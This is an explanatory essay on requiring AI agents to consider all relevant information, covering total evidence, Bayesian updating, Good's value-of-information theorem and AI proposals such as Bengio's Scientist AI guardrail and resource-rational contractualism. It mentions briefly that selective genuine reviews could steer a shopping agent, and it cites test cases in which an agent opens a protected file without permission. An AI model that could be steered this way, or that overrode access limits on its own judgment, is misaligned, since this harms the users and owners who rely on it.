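# Requiring AI agents to consider all relevant information: reasons, costs and risks

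## What does it mean to consider all available and relevant information?

A completeness requirement is a rule that an agent must consider all available and relevant information before it acts. The agent can be a person, a court or an AI agent, which is a software system that carries out tasks for someone by taking actions such as booking a flight or deleting a file. Some theories of rational belief, some legal duties and some proposals for making AI systems safe contain a version of the rule. The rule is useful because one missed fact can turn a sensible action into a harmful one. But considering information takes time, and acting too late can also do harm. Much of the difficulty with the rule comes from this conflict, and some comes from its wording, since "consider", "available" and "relevant" each have more than one meaning.

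### Three demands in one phrase

Considering all the information can mean using what one already has, gathering what one could get, or working out what the information implies. Suppose an AI assistant has to order dinner for eight people. Its inbox contains a message that one guest is allergic to nuts. The restaurant's website lists the ingredients of every dish, and the dessert contains marzipan, which is made from almonds. An assistant that ignores the message fails to use information it already has. One that takes the allergy into account but never opens the ingredient list fails to gather information. One that reads both but orders the dessert because the list doesn't contain the word "nuts" fails to work out what the information implies. The guest falls ill in all three cases, but more searching would have helped only the second assistant.

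Philosophers have mostly discussed the demand to use the information one already has. They call this the principle of total evidence, which requires a probability that guides belief or action to rest on all the evidence one has. Rudolf Carnap stated it in 1947. Ten years later, A. J. Ayer illustrated it with a racehorse called Eclipse, an example that Torsell (2024) discusses in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. A bettor knows that the champion jockey will ride Eclipse, along with many other things about the race. She can calculate the horse's chances from the jockey alone or from everything she knows. Both calculations may be mathematically correct, but she would surely rather bet on the one that uses everything she knows.

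Courts can also fail to consider all the available evidence. Taroni, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *The principle of total evidence reprised*, describe a murder trial in Venice in which the key evidence was a broken necklace from the defendant's flat. One laboratory found no DNA profile on it. Months later a second laboratory found the victim's, though nobody could rule out contamination. The investigators also had a fingermark in the victim's blood that matched neither the victim nor the defendant, shoe-marks that matched none of the defendant's shoes, and a set of the defendant's belongings with no trace of the victim's blood. According to Taroni and colleagues, the court considered only the second DNA result, and the defendant received a life sentence. They object that the laboratories had already done the other tests, so the court could have taken the results into account with almost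 no extra effort.

"Available" information can mean only what an agent already holds, or also whatever it could get with the means it has. The economist John Maynard Keynes, in his 1921 book on probability, took from Bernoulli the maxim that we must take into account all the information we have. He then asked whether to reinforce it with a second maxim, that we should get all the information we can, an idea he found in John Locke. Later in the book, as Torsell quotes him, Keynes doubted that even the two maxims together settle how to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* gives Carnap's formula as the total relevant evidence available to the scientist "or her scientific community" at the time, which does not quite settle what "available" covers. A result in a colleague's notebook is available to the community, but the scientist still has to ask for it.

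Many philosophers think the rules of rational belief govern only how one uses the evidence one already has. Flores and Woodard (2023), in *Epistemic norms on evidence-gathering*, call this the orthodox position. On this view, a person who believes exactly what her evidence supports has made no mistake as a believer, even if she has little evidence. If she should have looked further, the reason is practical or moral. They quote Stewart Cohen, who thinks that asking for more confuses rationality with curiosity. Flores and Woodard disagree, arguing that the line between evidence one has and evidence one could get is vague, and that drawing the right inferences from existing evidence is often hard, active work, as gathering evidence is. McWilliams (2023), in *Evidentialism and Epistemic Duties to Inquire*, starts from the orthodox requirement to fit one's beliefs to the evidence one has, and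 argues that meeting it sometimes requires inquiry.

For a rule about action, it matters little whether the duty to look further counts as epistemic or practical. An agent that deletes the wrong database because it never checked for a backup has failed its user either way. The bigger problem is that the line between having information and having to look for it is vague. An AI agent with access to a million stored files has them in one sense, but it still has to go and look in them. The statistician I. J. Good saw the same difficulty in 1967. According to Torsell, he suggested thinking of the evidence we have as a kind of record, and of consulting the record as one more observation. So using information one already has can take effort, though often a negligible amount.

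Considering all available information can require working out the implications of what one already knows. When Albert Einstein developed general relativity in 1915, astronomers had known for at least fifty years that the point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun advances at an anomalous rate. Einstein calculated that his new theory entails the anomaly while Newton's does not, and he became more confident in his theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* notes that he was right to, even though he had made no new observation.

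This demand is unworkable without some limit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, following the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, estimates that checking 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency would involve about 1.4 tredecillion items (a 43-digit number) and take an ultra-fast supercomputer 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia describes the items as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The figure matches the number of ways to label each belief true or false, which is 2 to the power of 140.) McLaughlin (1970), in *Rationality and Total Evidence*, examined the usual readings of the requirement to gather total evidence and concluded that it would be quite unreasonable to conduct an inquiry so as to satisfy any of them. He proposed that a rational inquirer should seek the optimal amount of evidence instead of all of it.

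### Evidence and probability

Evidence is information that bears on whether something is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* describes it as what confirms or refutes scientific theories, and as what matters to whether a belief is justified. Evidence seldom settles a question outright, so Bayesian philosophers use probabilities to express degrees of belief. A probability of 0 means the agent is certain that a claim is false, 1 means it is certain that the claim is true, and 0.8 means it is 80% confident that the claim is true.

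In 1931 the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson gave an example of how evidence changes a probability. A card drawn from a pack of 52 lies face down on the table. The pack has 12 court cards (jacks, queens and kings), so the probability that this is one of them is 12/52, or 3/13. A player then notices a mark on the back, and she knows that only one in five of the marked cards is a court card. Her probability that this is a court card should now be 1/5.

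That 1/5 is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. To find it, divide the probability that both hold by the probability of the thing given:

P(court card | mark) = P(court card and mark) / P(mark)

Hosiasson's example works without specifying how many cards are marked, but a number makes the step easier to follow. Suppose ten cards are marked, two of them court cards. Before the player sees the mark, each of the 52 cards has probability 1/52. Afterwards, she sets the probability of each of the 42 unmarked cards to zero and multiplies the other ten probabilities by the same factor so that they sum to 1. Each marked card now has probability 1/10, so the probability of a court card is 2/10. This procedure is Bayesian updating, which philosophers also call conditionalization.

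Often an agent knows the conditional probability the other way round, for instance how many court cards have a mark (two of the twelve) and not how many marked cards are court cards. Bayes' theorem converts one into the other. Write H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

With the cards this gives (2/12 × 12/52) / (10/52), which is 1/5 again.

Bayesian updating can't account for what Einstein did, because it changes a probability only when new evidence comes in, and he had none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard theory usually assumes that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning certain of every logical truth. This idealization avoids the question, because such an agent has already met the demand to work things out. Results about ideal Bayesian agents may therefore not apply to an agent that has to reason step by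 step.

In the same terms, information is relevant if it would change the probability of something the decision depends on. The mark on the card is relevant because it changes the probability of a court card from 3/13 to 1/5. If 3/13 of the marked cards were court cards, the mark would be irrelevant. Relevance also depends on what else the agent knows. The mark may be irrelevant to a player who does not know how the marks relate to the court cards. Recognising relevant information without first examining everything is a separate, hard problem.

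The definition is also very broad. Carnap complained that writers on probability often treat much of the available information as irrelevant. In a passage that Taroni and colleagues quote, he wrote that "cases of strict irrelevancy are much more rare than is usually assumed". If he was right, the word "relevant" excludes very little from "all available and relevant information", because nearly everything changes some probability slightly.

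### Information that could change the decision

A narrower class is more useful, but defining it requires an account of how beliefs lead to a choice. Decision theorists assign each possible outcome a number, its utility, which measures how good the outcome is or how strongly the agent prefers it. An action's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Decision theorists usually advise choosing the action with the highest expected utility.

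The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking it has utility 5 whether or not it rains, since the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it at home has utility 0 in rain and 10 in dry weather. The expected utility of taking it is 5, and that of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If taking the umbrella has utility 4, and leaving it has utility 2 in rain and 8 in dry weather, the outcomes are ranked as before, but leaving it now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. An AI agent usually acts on someone else's preferences, so it may also have to find out how much its user minds getting wet.

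Under the original utilities, a forecast that raises the probability of rain from 0.6 to 0.7 is relevant, but the walker still takes the umbrella, as she would have done without the forecast. If the forecast instead lowers the probability to 0.4, leaving the umbrella has expected utility 6, and she should leave it. Information is decision-relevant if it could change which action is best. The distinction between relevant and decision-relevant information matters in Good's proof about free evidence. As Torsell sets it out, looking before choosing raises expected utility only if what the agent might learn could change the choice.

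Applying this test to one item at a time would be a mistake, because items that don't change the decision individually can change it together. Suppose two independent weather reports would each, alone, lower the probability of rain from 0.6 to 0.52. Leaving the umbrella would then have an expected utility of 4.8, less than the 5 from taking it. Together, the reports lower the probability to about 0.44, and leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 5.6. An agent that ignored every item that didn't change the decision by itself would ignore both reports and wrongly take the umbrella.

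### A software update

One small decision is enough to try out most of the arguments about completeness. An agent looks after a computer system and must decide whether to install a software update tonight. The update is safe with probability 0.9 and faulty with probability 0.1, and the utilities are these:

| | Update is safe (0.9) | Update is faulty (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Install tonight | +10 | −50 |
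| Do not install | 0 | 0 |

Installing at once has expected utility 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 9 − 5 = 4. Not installing has expected utility 0. On this information alone, the agent should install, even though doing so will turn out badly one time in ten.

Before deciding, the agent could also run a test that flags 80% of faulty updates and 10% of safe ones. All three demands now apply. The agent should use the probabilities and utilities it already has. It could gather more information by running the test. If the test flags the update, the agent has to work out how likely the update is to be faulty. This is easy to get wrong, because 80% is the probability of a flag given a fault, while the agent needs the probability of a fault given a flag. Whether the test is worth running depends on how much its result could improve the choice and on the time and other resources it takes.

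Part of that cost may be the cost of delay, which is what an agent loses by acting later. This loss can be everything at stake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who sees an unsupervised child fall off a pier into a lake, freezes under the stress, and briefly delays helping. Anxiety causes this delay, but the child would be in the water just as long if the bystander spent the time finding out how deep the lake is. The update, as described so far, has no cost of delay. It would have one if it closed a security hole that attackers already knew about, because the system would stay open to them while the agent kept checking.

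## Why do some proposals require it?

Some proposals require completeness mainly because true information can mislead when other relevant information is missing. Philosophers studying probability noticed this problem long before AI agents existed, and several AI safety proposals now rely on versions of their solution.

### Two correct probabilities

Broad (1922), *Critical Notice*, a review of Keynes's book on probability, gives an example in which all we know about a man is that he has recently swallowed arsenic. On that information, he will very probably be dead within half an hour. Then we learn that he has also taken an emetic, a drug that causes vomiting, and the probability of his death becomes much lower. Broad says that neither probability is more correct than the other. Each correctly describes how strongly the evidence it is based on supports the claim that the man will die.

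Carnap thought about probability in a similar way. In *On Inductive Logic*, he describes the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis as a logical relation between two sentences. The probability therefore differs for each body of evidence, and a doctor deciding how to treat the poisoned man needs to know which one to act on. Under Carnap's principle of total evidence, she should use everything she knows. Carnap gives the example of a juror, who judges the case on the evidence presented at the trial plus any other relevant general knowledge.

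Ayer asked what justifies this principle. If both calculations of Eclipse's chances are correct, why should the bettor prefer the one that uses everything she knows? As Torsell explains the objection, a theory that treats probability purely as a logical relation can't justify that preference. Calling one of the probabilities "better informed" only restates the preference. Good replied in 1967 with an argument about decisions instead of logic. He proved that an ideal agent never lowers its expected utility by looking at free evidence before choosing.

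### How much evidence a probability rests on

In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) distinguished the probability of a claim from its weight, which is roughly the amount of relevant evidence there is. New relevant evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. He compares an urn that we know contains equal numbers of black and white balls with one that contains them in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 for both, but it has more weight for the first urn.

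In these terms, Bernoulli's maxim is to act on the probability with the greatest weight among those we can calculate, and Locke's is to increase the weight by finding out more. Locke wrote that anyone who judges without informing himself as fully as he can "cannot acquit himself of judging amiss".

But Bernoulli asked people to gather information as well as use it. In a Latin sentence that Keynes quotes in a footnote, he says that weighing one or two arguments is not enough, and that we must seek out all those we can learn of that seem relevant to the question. His maxim was therefore already close to a full completeness requirement.

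Keynes thought both maxims had limits. In his view, the best action is often to learn more when we know little and could easily do so. At some point further inquiry is no longer worth the trouble, but he saw "no evident principle" for finding that point.

Keynes also noticed a problem that more searching can't solve. Suppose two medical treatments each have a 0.7 probability of success. One estimate comes from thousands of patients, and the other from a handful who had a disease so rare that no more data exist. A doctor who knows all this has obeyed both maxims, but she can't tell from them whether the lack of data counts against the second treatment. Other things being equal, Keynes was inclined to prefer the action whose results we know most about, though he could find no way to calculate how much this should matter. An AI agent may likewise have considered all the available information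 and still know very little.

### True evidence for opposite conclusions

Someone who chooses which true facts to use can support both a conclusion and its opposite. Hempel's *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962) shows this with a patient, John Jones, who has a streptococcal infection and receives penicillin. Almost all such infections clear up quickly with penicillin, so Jones is almost certain to recover quickly.

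Suppose that 9,900 out of 10,000 treated patients recover quickly. Jones and the 100 patients who don't form a group in which at least 99% fail to recover quickly. By the same reasoning as before, Jones is almost certain not to recover quickly, and the premises of both arguments are all true.

The group is obviously rigged, since its definition names Jones. Hempel replies that the definition could instead use Jones's exact height, age, weight, blood pressure and so on, which hardly anyone else would match. Considering everything we know about Jones still avoids this problem. He belongs to the group only because someone built the definition around him, so his membership isn't evidence of how his infection will respond to penicillin.

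Hempel's other example uses 1,000 urns with 100 balls in each. Urn 1 has 99 white balls and one black ball, and all the other urns have only black balls. (Hempel's text gives urn 1 one white ball and 99 black ones, but his calculations are correct only if those numbers are reversed.) Someone draws a ticket numbered from 1 to 1,000, and then draws a ball from the urn with that number. The probability of a white ball is 1/1,000 × 99/100, or 0.00099, so an observer who knows only this procedure can be practically certain that the ball won't be white. But if the ticket is number 1, an observer who has seen it gives a white ball a probability of 0.99. Both observers reason correctly from true premises, but they reach opposite conclusions because only one of them knows the ticket number.

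Another fact might reverse the conclusion of a statistical argument, but not of a deductive one. If all sodium salts turn a flame yellow, and this crystal is a sodium salt, then it will turn the flame yellow whatever else is true of it. Most of an AI agent's conclusions about the world are statistical, and much of its evidence comes from other people. A seller who controls which genuine reviews a shopping agent reads could persuade it to buy almost anything without lying.

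Hempel pointed out that the two arguments about Jones don't strictly contradict each other, because "almost certain" only means almost certain relative to particular premises. That removes the contradiction, but a doctor still has to decide what to expect. The standard solution, which Carnap and Hempel both adopted, is to require the total evidence. (Explaining why something happened is a different matter. Hempel (1968), in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*, concludes that his rule for statistical explanations is independent of the principle of total evidence, although he had once treated it as a rough substitute.)

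### Does an ideal agent need the principle?

The philosopher Patrick Suppes doubted that rational agents need a separate principle of total evidence. His example in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence* (1966) is a man called Jones, who is between 50 and 60 years old and also between 55 and 65. Men in the older range are less likely to live another fifteen years, so the two facts give different probabilities for Jones. The usual response is to combine them, conclude that he is between 55 and 60, and use the probability for that age.

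Suppes objects that people estimate probabilities all the time without listing their evidence, for example when they forecast the weather or catch a ball. Writing down everything we know about a friend might be impossible. Even statisticians sometimes use only part of their experimental data because the full set would be too unwieldy. He also finds it suspicious that reasoning with probabilities should need a completely new principle when deductive logic doesn't.

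His alternative is to let the mathematics do the work. For any claim A and any piece of evidence B,

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)

If an agent knows B, then P(B) is 1 and P(not B) is 0, so P(A) equals P(A | B). An agent whose probabilities are consistent has therefore already taken B into account and doesn't need another rule requiring it to.

This works for an agent that has coherent probabilities for everything. For a real agent, keeping its probabilities coherent takes most of the effort, so a rule requiring it to check what it has left out can still be useful. Suppes himself thought the harder problem was deciding which information to take in. Someone who keeps listening to music in a burning house is irrational, and so is a driver on a fast road who admires the scenery for forty seconds. We recognise these mistakes easily but struggle to state the general principle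 behind them. Suppes said the problem doesn't arise for an omniscient God, or for a machine whose inputs are extremely simple and regular. Many computers in 1966 had inputs like that, but an AI agent that reads email and searches the web takes in far more varied information.

### What people would want if they knew more

Some proposals apply a completeness requirement to people's wishes, since people often want something only because they have missed a fact. On full-information accounts of a person's good, what is good for someone is roughly what she would want if she had all the relevant information.

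In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to all relevant available information. Available information is what the science of the day accepts and what public evidence supports, so a fact that nobody could yet discover doesn't make a desire irrational.

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton imagines a fully informed version of a person. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton asks what the informed version would want the actual person to want, not what he would want for himself, because the two are in different situations. For example, the actual Lonnie may badly need a doctor's advice that a fully informed Lonnie would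 have no use for.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar goal for a very powerful AI. It should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, wherever those wishes agree. He illustrated the role of knowledge with the example of someone who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Handing him box A would follow his instruction but wouldn't get him the diamond.

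Yudkowsky wanted to prevent a powerful AI from carrying out humanity's mistakes on an irreversible scale, and to stop its programmers from permanently imposing their own moral views on everyone else. In his proposal, the people with complete information are imaginary, and the AI has to predict what they would want from limited evidence about real people. It could use everything in its users' messages and still predict badly. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the system to be cautious where its predictions were too uncertain.

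Two philosophers have argued that a fully informed viewpoint may not exist. One of them, David Sobel, points out in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that choosing between possible lives requires knowing what each is like, and that some lives can be understood only by living them. One example is the life of an Amish person who has never learned what other ways of life are open to her. An adviser who has already experienced many other lives can't experience hers as she does, because not knowing about the alternatives is part of what makes it distinctive. The adviser could experience it after forgetting the other lives, but would then somehow have to remember all of them together to compare them.

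Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, asks why the adviser's opinion should count. Learning so much could change someone's personality and concerns to the point where the actual person had little reason to accept the adviser's judgment. A shy man who loves his village might not care what a version of himself who had lived a thousand lives would choose for him.

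If Sobel is right, more data and faster computers won't solve the problem, because there is no single set of fully informed wishes to calculate. Yudkowsky's proposal avoids part of this problem because it is based on what people would want if they knew more, not if they knew everything. But someone then has to decide how much more they should know, and that decision could change what the AI does.

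### Every theory that fits the data

Another proposal requires a complete set of explanations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. One part generates theories that could explain the data. The other answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighting each theory by its probability given the data.

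The software update shows why this might matter. Suppose an earlier update ended in a crash, and two theories explain the logs equally well. Either a disk failed by coincidence, or the updater corrupts files whenever it runs. If the theories were equally likely beforehand, an agent that considers both will put the chance of corrupted files tonight at about one half. An agent that settles on the disk theory will report that the update is safe, and no one reading its answer could tell that it ignored an equally good explanation.

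Bengio and colleagues want to prevent this kind of overconfidence. They suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability is too high.

Averaging can still be dangerous when the true theory predicts disaster but does not yet look very probable. In an earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues looked for an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true theory, which the system doesn't know. Their method gives special attention to theories that are reasonably plausible and predict a lot of harm. This is safer, but a guardrail that accounts for more pessimistic theories will also block more harmless actions.

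Considering every theory does not provide missing facts. A system that was never given the crash report can't learn from it, although it may at least remain suitably uncertain. No real system can list all the theories that fit its data, either. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to approximate a complete reasoner, with the approximation improving as the networks use more computing power.

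### Settling for less than everything

If real systems can only approximate completeness, a designer has to decide how close is close enough. McLaughlin's 1970 proposal to seek the optimal amount of evidence makes this question explicit. But he acknowledges that finding this amount requires a way to measure the value of evidence. Expected utility can provide one when the evidence serves a decision, though it is much less clear what a scientist who simply wants to know the truth should weigh against her time.

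A recent AI proposal tries to build the trade-off into the system's goal. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) starts from contractualism, the view that people with different values should settle what to do by asking what they would agree to under fair conditions. Ideally, everyone affected would negotiate with perfect information and unlimited time. Since this almost never happens, Levine and colleagues want AI systems to choose among less demanding substitutes. A system could ask the people concerned to negotiate, simulate their negotiation, imagine what would happen if everyone acted in the same way, or apply an existing rule.

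On this view, a rule records the result of an earlier agreement, and it can give the wrong answer when circumstances change. For example, a town might ban noise after 10 p.m. If every affected neighbour has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, enforcing the ban protects nobody. A police officer who doesn't know about the agreement would still reasonably enforce the ban. An AI system that knew about the agreement and understood the ban's purpose could recognise the exception.

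The conference version of the paper expresses the choice as a formula. (In their June 2025 preprint, Levine and colleagues had described the idea only in words.) The system chooses the procedure m that maximises

E[Δu₁(x_m) × Δu₂(x_m) × … × Δu_N(x_m) − C(m, x_m)]

Here x_m is the arrangement the procedure produces, each Δu is one person's gain from it compared with having no agreement, C is the cost of using the procedure, and E means expected value. Multiplying the gains, an idea from the mathematician John Nash, favours arrangements that benefit everyone. Gains of 3 and 4 give a product of 12, while gains of 6 and 1 give only 6, even though both pairs add to 7.

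Suppose an agent is settling a dispute between two flatmates. Applying the house rules has an expected product of 12 and costs 1, for a net value of 11. Simulating a negotiation has an expected product of 14 but costs 5, for a net value of 9, so the agent should apply the rules. If one flatmate has ten times as much to gain, the products rise to 120 and 140 and the net values to 119 and 135, so the agent should simulate the negotiation.

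This is sensible when the stakes really have changed, but the same switch occurs if someone measures that flatmate's utility in units a tenth of the size. Nash's product alone avoids this problem, because changing the scale multiplies every option's product by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. Once the formula subtracts a penalty for computing time, changing the scale can change the order. A designer would therefore have to decide beforehand how much computing time a given gain to each person is worth, and the formula provides no way to do this.

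Levine and colleagues also ran an experiment on 240 invented cases that an AI agent might face. In one, the agent must decide whether to open a research collaborator's protected file without permission when it can't reach the collaborator. In the 120 easy cases, following the usual rule and simulating a negotiation lead to the same answer. In the 120 hard cases, breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved. The researchers tested four models from 2025 and used the length of their answers to measure effort.

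When told to follow rules, the models gave short answers and had low accuracy on the hard cases. They were almost perfectly accurate on both kinds of case when told to simulate a negotiation, but their answers were the longest. In a third version, the models first judged how unusual the case was and how much was at stake, then chose between the two methods. This version fell between the other two in effort and accuracy, and seemed to help the smallest model most.

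The result shows that a prompt can make a model save effort on easy cases, but it is weak evidence that simulated negotiation leads to better decisions. Levine and colleagues wrote the cases themselves and used the contractualist ideal to decide the correct answers. They say a simulated negotiation can reveal that ideal, so a model told to reason that way had an obvious advantage. They also note that the cases may not represent the situations agents face.

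An agent also needs information to choose its method, because it must know something about a case before it can tell that the case is unusual or that the stakes are high. If it mistakes the collaborator's protected file for an ordinary one, it will apply the usual rule and may never look for the facts that would have shown the error.

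## Is free information ever worth refusing?

Good proved in 1967 that an agent maximising expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free information before it chooses. This is probably the best argument for requiring AI agents to consider all relevant information. But the proof depends on assumptions about the agent and the people around it, and when those assumptions don't hold, free information can be worth refusing.

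### What a free test is worth

With no further information, the agent in the software-update example should install tonight, for an expected utility of 4. Suppose it could first find out for certain whether the update is faulty. Nine times in ten it would learn that the update is safe, install it and gain 10. Otherwise it would leave the update alone and get 0. Its expected utility would then be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so perfect information is worth 9 − 4 = 5.

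The test is less reliable. It flags 80% of faulty updates and 10% of safe ones, so the probability of a flag is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a fault after each result:

P(faulty | flag) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 0.47

P(faulty | no flag) = 0.02 / 0.83 ≈ 0.024

The agent shouldn't install a flagged update. The update is slightly more likely to be safe than faulty, but a faulty update loses five times as much utility as a safe one gains, so installing it has an expected utility of about −18.2. Installing an unflagged update has an expected utility of about 8.55. An agent that tests first will therefore install 83% of the time, for an expected utility of 0.83 × 8.55, or 7.1. Installing without testing has an expected utility of 4, so the free test is worth 7.1 − 4 = 3.1.

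Splitting each action's expected utility between the two results shows where the gain comes from. Each entry below is the action's expected utility after a result, multiplied by the probability of that result.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install | −3.1 | +7.1 | 4 |
| Do not install | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that chooses before the test must pick a whole row, and the better row totals 4. If it chooses after the test, it can pick the better entry in each column, which gives 0 + 7.1 = 7.1.

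### The proof

Good made the same comparison for any number of actions, hypotheses and results. Write u_ij for the utility of action j if hypothesis H_i is true. An agent that chooses now has expected utility

max_j Σ_i P(H_i) × u_ij

Here Σ_i means adding up over all the hypotheses, and max_j means taking the highest total that any action offers. If the agent first observes which of the results E_1, E_2 and so on occurs, it will choose the best action given that result. Averaged over the possible results, its expected utility is

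Σ_k P(E_k) × max_j Σ_i P(H_i | E_k) × u_ij

By the definition of conditional probability, P(E_k) × P(H_i | E_k) equals P(H_i and E_k). The value of looking first is therefore

Σ_k max_j Σ_i P(H_i and E_k) × u_ij

Exactly one of the results will occur, so P(H_i) is the sum of P(H_i and E_k) over all of them. This means we can also rewrite the value of choosing now:

max_j Σ_k Σ_i P(H_i and E_k) × u_ij

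The last two formulas differ only in the order of "max" and the first "Σ". An agent that looks first picks an action separately for each result, while one that chooses now picks a single action for all of them. Picking separately can't be worse, because the agent can still pick the same action every time. The two values are equal only if the same action is best, or tied for best, after every possible result. Free information that isn't decision-relevant is therefore worth nothing, but it does no harm.

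Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares this to a government that wants to maximise the country's total after-tax income. It could impose one tax system everywhere, or give each state the system that works best there. Since everyone lives in exactly one state, the total can't be lower under the second policy.

Another argument for the result starts from how the agent will judge its decision to look once it has looked. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) points out that, whatever the agent learns, it will judge looking to have been at least as good as not looking, because its new probabilities will rate the action it now prefers at least as highly as the one it would have taken. The statistician Leonard Savage thought that anyone who would prefer an option whichever way a question turned out should prefer it before knowing the answer. In his example,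 a businessman would buy a property if the Democrats won the next election and would also buy it if the Republicans won, so he should buy it now. By the same principle, the agent should look.

### Who proved it first

Others proved the theorem before Good. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who died in January 1930, proved a similar result in a two-page note, which Brian Skyrms found in the university's archives in 1986. Hosiasson, who came up with the example of the marked playing card, published her version in 1931. Savage published a proof in 1954.

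Hosiasson considered someone who makes a series of bets. According to Torsell, she first assumed that the bettor's probabilities match how often the events happen, in which case more information never lowers the bettor's actual winnings. Her second argument drops this assumption and concludes only that more information never lowers the bettor's expected winnings. Pettigrew says that Hosiasson proved something more general, that the more informative of two free observations is never worth less. An agent with ten free reports therefore never expects to do better by reading only nine. This more general result is needed to justify requiring agents to consider all the information and not just some.

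For agents that only want accurate beliefs, Graham Oddie showed in 1997 that gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of their probabilities, and often raises it.

### Evidence the agent already has

The proof is about making a new observation, whereas Ayer asked about evidence we already have. Good's idea of consulting a record connects the two. Suppose someone ran the test on the update yesterday and saved the result in a file that the agent hasn't opened. The agent assigns a probability of 0.17 to the file containing a flag, so opening it is worth 3.1, the same as running the test.

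This argument applies to information that is stored but unread. If the agent already knows that the file contains a flag, it no longer has several possible results to average over, and a simpler argument applies. The agent now expects to lose 18.2 by installing, so it would be choosing an action it expects to be worse if it ignored the flag and installed anyway.

Graves (1989) thought Good's reasoning properly applied to this second kind of case, in which a decision-maker considers ignoring something she already knows. Graves extended the argument to information the decision-maker could acquire later by explicitly accounting for time. An agent that decides to look will be somewhat different by the time it acts on what it finds, and several of the exceptions below result from that difference.

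### What the proof assumes

Good's conclusion follows if all of these conditions hold:

- The agent has an exact probability for every hypothesis and result.
- It chooses the action with the highest expected utility.
- It will learn which one of a fixed set of results is true, and no two of them can be true together.
- It will update correctly and keep its present utilities, and it knows this in advance.
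- Its decisions to look and to act neither affect the facts that the outcome depends on nor provide evidence about them.
- Looking doesn't remove any of the available actions or change what other people do.
- Getting the information and working out what it implies cost nothing.

For each of the first six, there is a case where an apparently sensible agent would refuse free information, and perhaps pay to avoid it, although most of the list sounds harmless.

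### Probabilities that are not exact

Sometimes an agent knows so little about a claim that any exact probability would be arbitrary. Some philosophers therefore represent its beliefs with a whole set of probabilities. Good realised in 1974 that this creates a problem for his theorem, a point he credited to Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld. Seidenfeld later pursued it with Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish.

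*Trust the Evidence* (Molinari, 2023) gives an example with a fair coin. Jack knows whether a certain claim is true, and you know nothing about it. He paints over both sides of the coin so that you can't tell which is heads. Then he writes the correct answer, "true" or "false", on the heads side and the wrong answer on the tails side. You can bet on the next toss, winning $100 on heads and losing $90 on tails. Heads has a probability of 1/2, so the bet is worth $5 on average.

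Now suppose you watch the toss before deciding, and the coin lands with "true" facing up. It has landed heads only if the claim is true, and you have no idea how likely that is. You would be in the same position if "false" were facing up. Either way, your probability for heads spreads from exactly 1/2 to the whole range between 0 and 1, which philosophers call dilation.

A very cautious agent might judge each option by the least favourable probability in its set. It would refuse the bet after watching the toss, so beforehand it would pay almost $5 to bet without watching. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, likewise argue that an agent with a set of probabilities can do better by ignoring relevant information, because this avoids dilation. Other agents might follow a more permissive rule, which allows any option unless another is better on every probability in the set. Molinari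 shows that these agents may pay a small amount to avoid watching, but don't have to.

Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele reply that a version of the permissive rule also always allows an agent to accept free information. Molinari adds that agents with sets of probabilities still treat their better-informed selves as experts. This is somewhat reassuring, but an agent can treat someone as an expert and still pay to avoid hearing from them before placing a bet.

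No single probability in the set makes refusing the better choice. Someone who thought the claim had a 0.3 chance of being true would bet only if "false" came up, and watching first would raise her expected winnings from $5 to $21.50. The problem arises only because the agent won't settle on one probability. It could avoid the problem by acting on its best guess, although that guess may be hard to defend.

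### Caring about risk

Standard decision theory allows an agent to dislike losses by giving them very low utilities, but it doesn't allow the agent to care about how spread out the possible outcomes are. Lara Buchak has developed a theory that does, by letting an agent give extra weight to the worse outcomes.

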